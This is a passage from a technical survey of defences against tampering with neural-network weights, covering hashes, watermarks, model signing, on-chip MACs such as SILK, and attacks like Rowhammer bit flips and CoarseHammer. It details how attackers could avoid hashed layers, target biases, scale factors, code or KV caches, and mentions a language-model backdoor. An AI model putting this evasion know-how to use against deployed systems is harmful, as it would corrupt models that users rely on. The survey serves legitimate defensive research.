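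If an attacker alters two or more weights, a later change can restore the running value to what it would have been without tampering. Only one of the 256 possible values for the later weight does this, so the chance of missing the tampering is 1/256, or about 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate by changing between 2 and 16 values at random in a stream of 1,000. If an attacker alters several weights in each of two hashed layers, the chance of missing both is 1/65,536.

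An attacker who could calculate the hash would change one weight and then set another to the one value that restores the hash. To prevent this, the defender feeds the weights into the hash in a secret order. Without that order, the attacker cannot work out which change would compensate for another, even if they know the algorithm and the table.

To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers that an attack is most likely to hit. Progressive bit search mostly changes the signs of weights, so the defender scores each weight *p* by estimating how much the model's error would change if *p* changed sign. The score is proportional to (*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*)², where *L* is the error and ∂*L*/∂*p* is its rate of change as *p* varies. Each layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, because the search rarely hit the same layer more than about five times.

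The team ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of six 8-bit image classifiers, stopping each run when accuracy fell below chance. This took 3 to 90 bit flips on average, depending on the model. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet. ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 needed two layers, ResNet-34 three and MobileNetV2 five. Hashing only three layers of MobileNetV2 detected 96.2% of attacks. There were no false alarms.

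These rates count an attack as detected if at least one hash fails to match after all the flips. By then, flips in other layers could already have done harm. Detecting every individual flip required hashing seven layers of ResNet-18 and eight of ResNet-20. If a hash doesn't match, the operator removes the model from memory and reloads the original weights.

The larger weakness is that the experiments used an attack that did not try to avoid the hashed layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but they tested only the ordinary search, which targets the most sensitive layers, where the hashes are. An informed attacker would target other layers, as the targeted attacks in *T-BFA* successfully did when they could not alter the last layer. The 100% detection rate is therefore good evidence only about attackers who do not know, or do not care, where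 the hashes are. Hashing every layer would leave no unhashed layer to attack, but storage and computing time grow with each layer added.

### VerIDeep: inputs that reveal small changes

RADAR and HASHTAG need to read the weights. A company that runs its model on a rented cloud service may only be able to send inputs and see answers. It could ask the provider for a hash, but a dishonest provider could return the hash of the original model while running a different one. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) therefore checks the model through its answers.

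Ordinary inputs are poor at this, because a targeted attack deliberately leaves most answers unchanged. VerIDeep looks for inputs whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. In a model with a single weight, *y* = *wx*, raising *w* by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 if *x* is 1 and by 0.1 if *x* is 10. The larger input makes the change easier to see. For a real network *f* with weights *W*, the sensitivity of an input *x* is

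*S* = ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²,

which means taking the rate of change of every output with respect to every weight considered, squaring each one and adding them up. The team considered the weights in the last layer, because the attacks they studied all change it.

The customer starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase *S*, stopping before the image looks noticeably different. The test images need to look like normal traffic because a provider who recognized them might answer them with a clean copy of the model. Before uploading the model, the customer records its answers to these images. The customer later sends the same images to the cloud service and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

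One image is often not enough to detect tampering, because if a neuron outputs zero for that image, changing the weights that carry its signal onwards has no effect on the answer. VerIDeep therefore generates many images and repeatedly picks the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In a face-recognition model, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Changes to weights leading from the remaining neurons could still go unnoticed.

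The table shows how often VerIDeep detected four kinds of tampering when the service returned only its top answer. The first row covers a trojan, another name for a backdoor.

| Change to the model | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a face-recognition model | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.68% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
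| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.90% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.29% | 84.68% | 95.23% | 99.14% |

Two ordinary images detected the general attack on stop signs only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned its top three answers, a single sensitive image was enough to detect tampering in all four cases. There were no false alarms, because the unaltered model always gave the same answer to the same image. A legitimate update would also set off the alarm, so the customer has to make new images after each update.

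None of these tests used bit flips. The closest test added random noise to some of the weights in a single-layer face recognizer, and VerIDeep detected more than 95% of changes that affected 1% of the weights. In ResNet-18, 1% would be about 116,000 weights, whereas a bit-flip attack may change a dozen. Each flip changes a weight much more than retraining typically does, which should help detection. But the sensitivity formula assumes small changes, so it is unclear how well it predicts the effect of flipping a weight's top bit.

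He, Zhang and Lee note that a general loss of accuracy is easy to detect with ordinary inputs. Thirteen flips that reduce a classifier to chance would therefore be easy to detect without VerIDeep. VerIDeep would be more valuable against targeted attacks, in which a few flips change the answer only on chosen inputs, but there is the least evidence that it works against these. Even if it does, an attack remains hidden until the customer next sends the test images.

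### DeepDyve: a small second network

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) checks the model's behaviour rather than a stored signature. It runs a small network, the checker, alongside the main one on every input as it arrives. If the two agree, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, the main network processes the input again, and the system accepts its new answer whether or not the checker agrees.

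The checker should agree with an undamaged main network as often as possible, even when the main network is wrong. Yu Li and colleagues therefore train it partly on the main network's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. A larger checker agrees more often, which avoids unnecessary repeats, but takes more computing itself. If α is the checker's width as a fraction of the main network's, its computing cost is about α² of the main network's. The team found that the rate of agreement is roughly *b* − *a*/α, where *a* and *b* are constants measured for each task. The total extra computing is then

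α² + 1 − *b* + *a*/α,

which is lowest when α is the cube root of *a*/2. On CIFAR-10, *a* was 0.003, so the best checker was about 11% as wide as the main network.

The defender can also simplify the checker's task. If cats and dogs cause many disagreements, the checker can treat them as one class. This triggers fewer repeats, but the checker can no longer detect a flip that makes the model classify a dog as a cat. The defender should merge only classes whose confusion does little harm. Misreading a stop sign as a yield sign could cause a crash, though the reverse error may be acceptable.

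The team tested 8-bit networks on four image datasets. With all errors weighted equally, the checker flagged between 76% and 95% of the wrong answers caused by random bit flips and between 97.9% and 99.98% of those caused by progressive bit search. A simpler check, based on abnormally large signals inside the network, caught at most 13% of the errors caused by random flips. When undamaged networks disagree, the system only repeats the computation, so the final answer does not change.

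These figures measure how often the checker notices a wrong answer. The system corrects that answer only if the fault disappears before the second run. Yu Li and colleagues assume that it does, because Rowhammer takes minutes to prepare and an attacker could not repeat the fault in time. That is reasonable for a brief error in a calculation. But a flipped bit in a stored weight normally stays flipped until something rewrites it, so the attacker would not need to repeat the fault. The main network would give the same wrong answer again, and DeepDyve would accept it.

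Javaheripi and Koushanfar make the related criticism that accepting the repeated answer leads to a low detection rate. DeepDyve could reload the weights whenever a disagreement survives the second run, but most such disagreements would be harmless. The undamaged networks disagreed on about 8% of images in CIFAR-10 and about 24% in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. A sudden rise in the disagreement rate might still reveal an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack on rare inputs would barely affect it.

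Yu Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who damages both networks so that they agree on a wrong answer. They estimate that if random faults hit both networks, the faulty answers would match 8.9% of the time with 10 classes and 0.49% of the time with 200. Damaging the checker alone only causes extra repeats. But an attacker who makes lasting changes to the main network's weights would not need the checker to agree.

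### DeepAttest: a licence mark in the weights

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), the only verification method in Wu and colleagues' survey, has a mainly commercial purpose. It is meant for a company that sells AI hardware and wants its devices to run only the models it has licensed. The company puts a device-specific mark in each licensed model, and the device checks for that mark.

The company creates the mark by training the model a little further with an added penalty. Let *w* be a list of averaged weights from a chosen layer, *X* a secret matrix and *f* the device's fingerprint. The penalty is the mean squared difference between *f* and *Xw*, so training adjusts the weights until *Xw* produces the fingerprint. Many sets of weights work about equally well in a network, so the weights can change in this way without losing accuracy.

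The device keeps the secret values in its TEE, the protected part of the processor. To check the model, it copies the marked layer into the TEE, calculates the fingerprint and compares it with the stored copy. If even one bit differs, the device refuses to run the model. It runs this check when a model starts, when the operating system reports a change to the model's memory, and at regular intervals set by a timer inside the TEE.

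This should work well against someone who loads an entirely different model, since an unmarked network is very unlikely to produce the right fingerprint. A few bit flips are harder to detect because the fingerprint calculation reads only the marked layers and misses any flip elsewhere. Those layers held only 10.1% to 12.6% of each model tested, according to the team's later summary, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*.

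Chen and colleagues include memory tampering in their threat model, but their attacker alters randomly chosen blocks. To detect this, they shuffle the weights in memory so that the marked ones are spread throughout. If 10% of the weights carry the mark and an attacker overwrites 100 weights at random, the chance of missing every marked one is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. With 13 flips in randomly chosen weights, it is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. An attacker who knows which layer carries the mark can avoid that layer.

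The fingerprint check may miss even a flip in the marked layer. It averages weights and converts the result to a string of bits, so one altered weight may not change any of the bits. In the team's experiments, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the marked layer caused many fingerprint errors, which shows that heavy damage breaks the mark but not that thirteen flips would. The operating system's report of changed memory might trigger a check sooner, but Rowhammer changes memory without an ordinary write, so the system may have nothing to report.

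DeepAttest is therefore better suited to confirming which model a device is running than to confirming that every weight is intact. Because it is the survey's only example, verification looks weaker against small changes than it has to be. The simple hash in HASHTAG, which has no role in licensing, always detects a single altered weight in any layer it covers.

*AttestLLM* (2025) applies watermark checks to large language models on personal devices. Checking every layer would take too long, so the TEE checks a few random layers each time the model generates a set number of words or word fragments. Suppose an attacker has altered one layer out of 32 and each check covers four. A single check has an 87.5% chance of missing that layer, but the chance that 35 checks all miss it is less than 1%. This improves on a fixed mark because the attacker cannot know which layers to avoid. However, the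 altered model may produce a good deal of text before a check reaches the right layer, and the watermark must still be sensitive enough to register the change.

### Watermarks made to break

A fragile watermark should fail when anyone alters the model. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as detecting any tampering as sensitively as possible. A licensing mark, by contrast, mainly has to identify the right model reliably.

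Some fragile watermarks are embedded in the weights. According to *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023), these can effectively detect changes to the marked layer, but the defender must be able to read that layer. Like DeepAttest, they can miss flips outside it unless the mark covers every layer.

Other methods use trigger inputs, chosen so that the model's answers should change when its weights do. One simple way to make a trigger is to find an image close to the boundary between two classes. If the model gives "cat" a score of 50.1% and "dog" 49.9%, a very small change in the weights could reverse the answer, whereas an image labeled "cat" with 99% confidence would probably keep its label. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* classifies fingerprints made from such sensitive inputs as a type of fragile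 watermark, a category that would include VerIDeep.

Triggers can be made without changing the model. Some earlier methods retrained the model to respond to them, which gives up one of verification's main advantages. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) instead trains a separate network to generate triggers for an unmodified classifier. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) extends trigger-based verification to networks that produce images, and reports that its method verified integrity better than two robust watermarks.

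Sensitivity is still the main difficulty. Gao and colleagues consider earlier fragile watermarks too insensitive for practical use and their test inputs too slow to generate. Any method that checks a limited number of answers has the same problem with targeted attacks, because the attacker tries to leave those answers unchanged. A defender who can read the weights has little reason to rely on such a method, since a matching hash of all the weights is stronger evidence that they are intact. Fragile triggers may be the best option when only the model's answers are available.

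## Cryptographic checks while the model runs

RADAR's 2-bit checksums and HASHTAG's 8-bit hashes are so short that altered weights can match them by chance. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. SHA-256 works without a secret key because knowing the algorithm doesn't help an attacker find changes that preserve the hash. If a model file's hash matches the trusted value when the operator loads it, the file is almost certainly intact.

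A matching hash only covers the bytes that were hashed, though. A server typically reads the file once, copies the weights into memory and runs the model from that copy. If a bit later flips in memory, the file on disk is still correct, and hashing it again will not reveal the change.

### What model signing guarantees

The trusted hash has to come from a source the attacker can't edit, and model signing provides one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model, including configuration files as well as weights, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is genuine and then compare it with the hashes of the files they received.

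According to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, a valid signature guarantees that nobody tampered with the files between signing and checking, but not that the model performs well. The coalition recommends checking the signature just before loading the model from disk into memory. It also reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

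*BadEngram* (2026) shows how to hide a backdoor in a language model's lookup memory, and also tests such a check. The check accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, identifying exactly the six arrays of weights that the researchers had changed. They note that it would miss a malicious model signed by its own publisher, a compromised signing system, or a change made after the check.

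Even a check just before loading leaves a gap, because an attacker could alter the weights after the check, on their way to the GPU. Hashing on a CPU is also slow. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a 100 GB model takes several minutes. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, narrow the gap by hashing the model on the GPU as it loads. GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, and their GPU version was up to 269 times as fast. But they consider only tampering before the model reaches GPU memory.

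Faster hashing reduces the overhead of repeating the check while the model runs. An example command in Spoczynski and Melara's paper rechecks a running model every 30 seconds, so tampering could go undetected for up to about 30 seconds. They say monitoring after the initial check is usually absent or limited.

If the system rehashes data each time it uses them, there is almost no time for tampering to go undetected. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes this for the KV cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results about text it has already read. If a cached block's hash no longer matches, the system discards the block and recomputes it. Doing the same for weights is much harder, because a typical language model reads nearly all of them for every word or word fragment it produces.

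### How much data each tag should cover

Some chip designs check data as it moves from memory to the processor. Each block of data is stored with a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed with a key that never leaves the chip. When the chip reads the block, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one.

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the tag has to cover the block's address and a version number as well as its data. The address reveals when an attacker has copied a valid block to the wrong place, and the version number reveals a replay attack, in which an attacker puts back an old block together with its old tag. General-purpose processors need a tree of further hashes to protect the version numbers. Weights don't change while a model answers questions, so MgX can keep a single version number for the whole model on the chip.

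The harder choice is how large a block of data each tag should cover. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, calculate that an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to memory traffic. The same tag for every 512 bytes adds about 1.6%, and a 16-byte tag for every 8,192 bytes adds 0.2%.

But the chip can't check a tag until the last byte of the block arrives. With large blocks, it must either hold the whole block and wait, or start computing with weights that may have been altered. *Obsidian* (2024) notes that a large block can also force the chip to read data it doesn't otherwise need to complete the check. Xuan and colleagues describe the extreme case, a single MAC for the whole model, which requires no tag traffic but can't reveal tampering until the computation has finished.

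A chip can safely compute on data before checking it if it holds back the results until the check passes. This gets harder when the data determine what the chip does next, for instance when a table in memory contains the next address to read. The chip must then either use an unverified address or wait until the whole block has been checked.

### SILK: check bits inside the weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to allow frequent checks without frequent tags by hiding most of the check bits in the weights themselves. It is meant for chips that run language models with low-precision weights, mainly INT4 (4 bits per weight).

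SILK divides INT4 weights into units of 256 bytes, or 512 weights. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight moves it by only one step, so SILK uses these 512 lowest bits as the unit's cover bits. They must satisfy 36 conditions. Each condition requires a secret selection of the cover bits to contain an odd or an even number of ones. In symbols,

*Hz* = *c* (mod 2),

where *z* is the list of 512 cover bits, *c* is the 36-bit check, and *H* is a secret table of zeros and ones that says which cover bits belong to each condition.

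A small example shows why the defender can choose which bits to flip. Suppose the cover bits are 1011. One condition requires an even number of ones among bits 1, 2 and 4, counting from the left, and another requires an even number among bits 2 and 3. The cover bits meet the first condition but not the second. Flipping either bit 3 alone or bits 1 and 2 together satisfies both, so the defender can pick whichever change harms the model less. With 512 bits and only 36 conditions, the defender has an enormous number of valid choices.

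### Adding each unit's cover bits one step late

The check should depend on every bit of the data, or an attacker could change the bits it leaves out. But writing the check into the cover bits changes the data, which would change the check. SILK avoids this problem by adding each unit's cover bits to the calculation one step late.

The calculation is a chain that starts from a secret key. Let *u*ⱼ be the higher bits of unit *j*, *z*ⱼ its cover bits and *S*ⱼ the state of the chain. Then

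*S*ⱼ = *P*(*S*ⱼ₋₁, *u*ⱼ, *z*ⱼ₋₁),

where *P* is a scrambling function from Ascon, a family of lightweight ciphers. The check *c*ⱼ comes from *S*ⱼ. For unit 5, the chain takes in that unit's higher bits and the cover bits of unit 4, and produces a check. The defender then adjusts the cover bits of unit 5 to match, and those bits enter the chain with unit 6. After 32 units, the chain takes in the last cover bits and produces a 128-bit tag, which the defender stores separately. One 16-byte tag for every 8,192 bytes of weights accounts for the 0.2% of extra data.

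The chip repeats these steps as it reads the weights, so it needs only one pass. If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight in unit 5, the check for unit 5 changes, and the stored cover bits have about a 1 in 2³⁶ chance of matching it. If the attacker flips a cover bit instead, the check stays the same, but the cover bits should no longer match it. Even if they did, the altered bit would enter the chain with unit 6 and change every later check.

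### Repairing the rounding error

Changing even the lowest bits can hurt an INT4 model, because one step is a large change when a weight has only 16 possible values. On TinyLlama, a small language model, writing the checks into fixed positions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bit flips reduced the increase to 0.45%.

Compensating for the remaining error reduced it further, to 0.07%. SILK adds its checks during GPTQ, a common method of quantizing language models that rounds the weights in stages. After each stage, GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel some of the error. For example, if the rounded weights push an output up by 0.02 on typical text, the remaining weights can move slightly to pull it back down. SILK makes its flips before this adjustment, so the later weights compensate for the flips as well.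 It estimates the harm from a set of weight changes Δ*w* as

Δ*w*ᵀ*M*Δ*w* + 2*γ*ᵀΔ*w*,

where *M* measures the error that would remain after compensation and *γ* accounts for errors in weights already fixed. The search starts with the 96 cheapest positions in each unit.

Perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average across the symmetric INT4 models tested, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on six standard tasks changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points. Embedding the checks takes about twice as long as GPTQ alone, and the defender must repeat it for each key. Two devices with different keys would therefore hold slightly different weights, and neither copy would match the publisher's signed hashes.

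### Release, confirm and commit

A 36-bit check is too weak to rely on alone. The defender picks the least harmful flips, so the cover bits may reveal something about the secret conditions. In the team's tests, an informed attacker improved the odds of passing a single check by up to 9 bits, a factor of about 500. SILK therefore lets the chip do more with a unit of weights as evidence accumulates.

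| Gate | When it opens | What the chip may do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The unit's own check passes | Hold the unit in a buffer |
| Confirm | The next *N* units also pass | Use the unit in computation |
| Commit | The 128-bit tag matches | Let the results leave the chip |

If *N* is 1, unit 5 waits until unit 6 passes. The last units in a segment wait for the tag. The chip allows 64 failures before it locks the key, so the chance that a false unit enters computation is roughly 64/2³⁶, or 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion). Even then, the unit's results can't leave the chip until the tag matches. The chance of forging the tag within the same limit is 64/2¹²⁸, or 2⁻¹²². A higher *N* strengthens confirmation but delays the computation further.

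These are nominal figures for each key. They leave out attempts to compute the key elsewhere and treat Ascon's scrambling function as ideal. An attacker with many devices also gets more attempts. Qi and colleagues could not test odds this small directly, so they shortened the checks to 4–8 bits, where forgeries succeed often enough to count. The results agreed with their formula. In simulations of the full circuit, none of the tampering they tried produced any output.

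SILK also covers the scale factors, which RADAR's sums leave out, by placing them in a separate protected region. It protects activations (the signals passing between layers) and the KV cache as well. Because these change as the model runs, there is no time to optimize the flips, so SILK uses spare codes where it can. An INT8 number that only ranges from −127 to 127 leaves the code −128 unused, so that code can serve as a second zero, and the choice between the two zeros stores one check bit. When a block has too few zeros, SILK overwrites some low bits. These runtime checks raised perplexity by at most 0.4%.

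### Speed and chip area

Qi and colleagues simulated reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, at 4 bytes per clock cycle. The ordinary MAC designs in the table use a short tag for each 256- or 512-byte block and a longer tag for every 32 blocks.

| Design | Extra time | Extra stored data |
|---|---|---|
| SILK (*N* = 1) | 0.41% | 0.2% |
| MACs on 256-byte blocks | 1.95% | 1.76% |
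| MACs on 512-byte blocks | 1.19% | 0.88% |
| One MAC per 8,192 bytes, computing before the check | 0.25% | 0.2% |

Computing first is therefore slightly faster than SILK when the chip reads weights in order, but slower when the chip must verify an address before it can make its next read. Looking up addresses for the KV cache added 0.41 percentage points to SILK's running time and 6.07 points to the compute-first design's. Qi and colleagues also argue that computing with unverified data makes a chip harder to prove correct and may leak information.

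SILK's advantage depends on reading data in order, as language models mostly do when generating text. To read 512 bytes from the middle of a segment, the chip has to start the chain from the beginning, and a random read of this size transferred 8.7 times as much data as the chip needed.

The checking logic takes up 28% more area than the version with MACs on 256-byte blocks. SILK's guard circuit, including its memory, takes up about a quarter as much area as the test accelerator. That accelerator is small, so the share might be lower on a larger chip, but a faster chip would also need faster checks.

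These results all come from circuit simulation and estimates based on a research model of a 7-nanometre process. Nobody has reported a manufactured SILK chip. The design needs its own circuit between memory and processor, so an operator couldn't add it to an existing graphics card through software.

### What SILK assumes

Qi and colleagues assume that an attacker can read, change, reorder or replay anything outside the chip. This includes using Rowhammer and rewriting the weights through ordinary memory writes, which error-correcting memory would accept as valid. An attacker who rewrites the weights can't produce matching checks without the key.

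The protection depends on the chip, the key stored on it and the software that embeds the checks. An attacker who controlled that software could embed valid checks in altered weights. The checks would also pass if the operator authorized a model that was already malicious, a case Qi and colleagues exclude from their claims. They also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

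The design also does not cover denial of service. When a check fails, SILK discards the pending results, and after 64 failures it locks the key. An attacker who can keep flipping bits may therefore be able to stop the model from answering, even if they cannot make it give a false answer.

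## Which attacks each family covers

Supporters of each family claim that it works generally. They argue that a hardened model's protection applies to every answer, and that an exact signature changes regardless of the attacker's goal. Researchers have mostly tested these claims by flipping bits in quantized weights. But a model's answers also depend on biases, scale factors, program code and temporary data, and an attacker can change those instead.

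### The few parameters kept at high precision

Random bit flips do little to most quantized models unless they land in the small share of parameters kept in a more precise format. CoarseHammer, the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, targets those parameters and can use a flip at any of their bits. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, but not its weights or gradients.

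In image and audio networks, the targets are biases, constants the network adds to its sums. One bias usually serves a whole channel, a group of outputs that respond to the same feature in different places. In language models, the targets are mainly normalization weights, which rescale the signals between layers.

A network that calculates in integers stores each bias as a 32-bit integer with its own scale *s*. Flipping bit *k* changes the bias by *s* × 2ᵏ, whatever its value. If *s* is 0.0002, flipping bit 16 changes the bias by about 13, and flipping bit 30 changes it by more than 200,000. By comparison, the top-bit flip in the earlier INT8 example changed a single weight by 1.28. The network also adds the altered bias to every output in the channel, so flipping one of the highest bits pushes the whole channel to its upper or lower limit on every input.

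To measure this, the team flipped one random bit at a time in six image and audio networks and recorded the squared change in the final scores. A flip in the median group of biases caused 65 to 12,000 times the squared change of a flip in the median group of INT8 weights, or roughly 8 to 110 times the change in the scores themselves. In ResNet-18, the median flip in the high-precision values cut accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in the quantized weights did not reduce it.

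CoarseHammer therefore needs few flips. On four of the networks, its median successful run took 2 to 4 flips, while progressive bit search took 6 to 19 to reach chance accuracy. The hardest language model to attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took CoarseHammer 24. These counts assume that every flip the attacker tries happens.

The attack also works on memory that is hard to corrupt. In simulated memory with one flippable bit per 100 million, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three attacks that depend on specific bits never succeeded. On a real desktop computer, the median run reduced all four language models to chance accuracy and cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%. GPUHammer's eight flips were too few for an attack that needs thirteen specific changes, but eight may be enough for an attacker who can use almost any flip in the right group of parameters.

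Compressing the weights further did not help, because the sensitive parameters stay at high precision. CoarseHammer succeeded in 96% of runs on both the 6-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Retraining the model during the attack helped only a little. Across 50 rounds of retraining, accuracy still fell to chance in every run on four of the six networks, in 92% of runs on ResNet-18, and in 44% on ResNet-50.

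The first of the two defences tested was range restriction, a form of hardening that cuts off any signal larger than those the layer produced on training data. It left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six networks. An INT8 network already limits its signals, and in 91% of the layers the new limits were the same as the old ones. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

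The second was DeepDyve, which compares the main network's answers with those of a small checker. The team assumed that an attacker who could find the sensitive parameters in one network could find them in the other, and flipped 20 bits in each. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96% of inputs, compared with 9% in normal operation. An operator would certainly notice that something was wrong, but DeepDyve could not correct the answers, because repeating the calculation on a damaged network gave another wrong one.

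The paper argues that several other defences would fail, but does not test them. Binarization does not convert the high-precision parameters because doing so would reduce accuracy too much. RADAR concentrates on the top bits of INT8 weights, and HASHTAG on the layers that a gradient search would choose. ObfusBFA moves sensitive weights and relies on misdirected flips doing little harm, which is a poor assumption for the high-precision parameters.

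Verification can easily cover the high-precision parameters by including them in an exact signature. This adds almost no overhead, because they take up no more than about 1.3 MB in an 8-bit language model with 3.2 billion parameters. Hardening has no equally easy fix, although a chip that keeps these parameters in its own memory would protect them from the demonstrated attack.

### Scale factors

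One scale factor may apply to a whole layer, a channel or a short block of weights. Suppose 32 INT4 weights share a scale of 0.01, stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. Flipping the scale's lowest exponent bit doubles all 32 weights, and flipping its top exponent bit multiplies them by 65,536. A flip in the scale can therefore do more damage than quantization normally allows.

The evidence on damaged scales comes mostly from arithmetic, because experiments on quantized models tend to hold the scales fixed. For example, *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) flips one bit of an INT8 weight and then converts the result with the original scale, so it measures the harm from a damaged weight but not from a damaged scale.

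Hardening the integers does not protect the scale. A binary layer may be even more exposed, since all its weights share one scale and a single bit flip there changes every weight. The damage would depend on how the next layer handles the larger or smaller signals.

An exact signature that includes the scales, such as SILK's, detects a changed scale. RADAR's signature doesn't include them. Scales can take up far more space than biases. In the example above, each block has 128 bits of weights and 16 bits of scale, so scales make up about 11% of the stored data.

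### Compiled code and shared libraries

Some developers compile a network into a standalone program, turning the steps of its calculation into machine instructions. An attacker can then change an instruction without altering any parameters. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped every bit in the code of 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced accuracy to that of random guessing. Each program had between 11,588 and 45,369 such bits.

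About four-fifths of these flips made the program give the same answer to most inputs. For example, a flip can turn an ordinary instruction into one that ends the current step early. If that happens in the final layer, the program may pass on a list of zeros whatever the image.

Yanzuo Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization makes no notable difference to these attacks. By their count, quantizing DenseNet-121 did reduce the share of damaging bits from 2.79% to 0.52%, but nearly 14,000 such bits remained, and an attacker needs only one.

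Networks that run in ordinary software frameworks also depend on code, because they pass much of their arithmetic to shared libraries, which several programs may use at once. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked this code with a single bit flip. They report that their attack, FrameFlip, evaded all known defences because those defences protected the model rather than the library code. Places where a flip does harm are much rarer in these libraries than in compiled networks. When Yan and colleagues reversed each of 154,554 branching instructions in one such library, only 85 of the reversals reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy and 148 others caused a crash or timeout.

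Neither family, in its basic form, covers attacks that change the program's instructions rather than its weights. Hardened weights still go through the wrong calculation, and their hash still matches because they haven't changed. The altered instruction may also make the program skip the check, so the hash is never compared.

Yanzuo Chen and colleagues designed BitShield to protect compiled networks, including the code that does the checking. One part examines the model's behaviour on each input. It calculates how the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the answer into an even guess across all classes:

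*g* = ∂*D*(*u*, *y*)/∂*w*,

where *y* is the model's list of class probabilities, *u* gives every class the same probability, *D* measures the distance between the two, and *w* is the layer's weights. BitShield adds up the absolute values in *g* and checks whether the total is normal.

BitShield takes the normal range from the training data and widens it at each end. If the training totals run from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, it reduces the lower limit by 0.3 × (5 − 2) and raises the upper limit by 0.3 × (10 − 5), so it accepts any total from 1.1 to 11.5.

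The other part computes a checksum of the program's code before each layer and stops the program if the checksum is wrong. An attacker could flip a bit to skip that comparison, so BitShield also makes the behavioural check depend on the checksum. During compilation, it uses the correct checksum to scramble numbers that the behavioural check needs. The running program unscrambles them with the checksum it has just computed. If someone has altered the code, the numbers come out wrong and the total should fall outside the normal range.

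In simulations, attackers who knew the design tried to reduce accuracy by at least 3%. They succeeded 98.75% of the time against unprotected programs and 2.49% against BitShield. None of the 5,000 attacks on code succeeded, but in 2,346 of them the attacker found no usable bit to flip, so part of this result may depend on how vulnerable the simulated memory was. BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average.

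In BitShield's tests, attacks on weights still succeeded 7.48% of the time, or 15.29% when the attacker could rule out up to 90% of the candidate bits to avoid triggering the behavioural check. An exact hash would have detected all of these changes, provided its own code still ran. The tests also provide little evidence about targeted attacks, which may reduce accuracy by much less than 3%.

BitShield protects only compiled programs, so it does not cover models that run in general frameworks such as PyTorch. Yan and colleagues write that it also cannot protect quantized models whose gradients are unavailable. They say that shared libraries had no defence before ObfusBFA, which inserts dummy operations into both code and models.

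### Cached attention data

Language-model servers also hold data created after the publisher signed the model or the defender hardened it. If many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can process that text once, store the results in its KV cache, and reuse them. A flipped bit in those results can affect every request that reuses them.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* simulates single bit flips in vLLM, a widely used open-source server. In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, flips at 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the answers fluent and on topic. One answer suggested "Oxygen" instead of the original "Helium" as the name of an atom. Flipping the lowest bit changed about 20% of the answers, while flipping the top exponent bit changed 92% and usually produced repetitive nonsense that an operator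 could easily detect.

Many of the subtler changes were harmless rewordings, and a single random flip gives the attacker little control over what changes. More worryingly, the damage showed no sign of fading over 100 successive requests. Requests with a different opening were unaffected in all 120 trials that included them, so an operator who tested the server with such requests would have found nothing wrong.

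The hash check proposed in the same paper caught all 120 flips in its test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 ordinary requests. It runs before the server schedules each reuse, so a flip after the check can still affect one batch of requests. A newly cached block is also briefly unprotected until the server records its hash. The hash shows only that the block has not changed since the server made it. If the weights were already altered, the server would compute a wrong block and record a valid hash for it.

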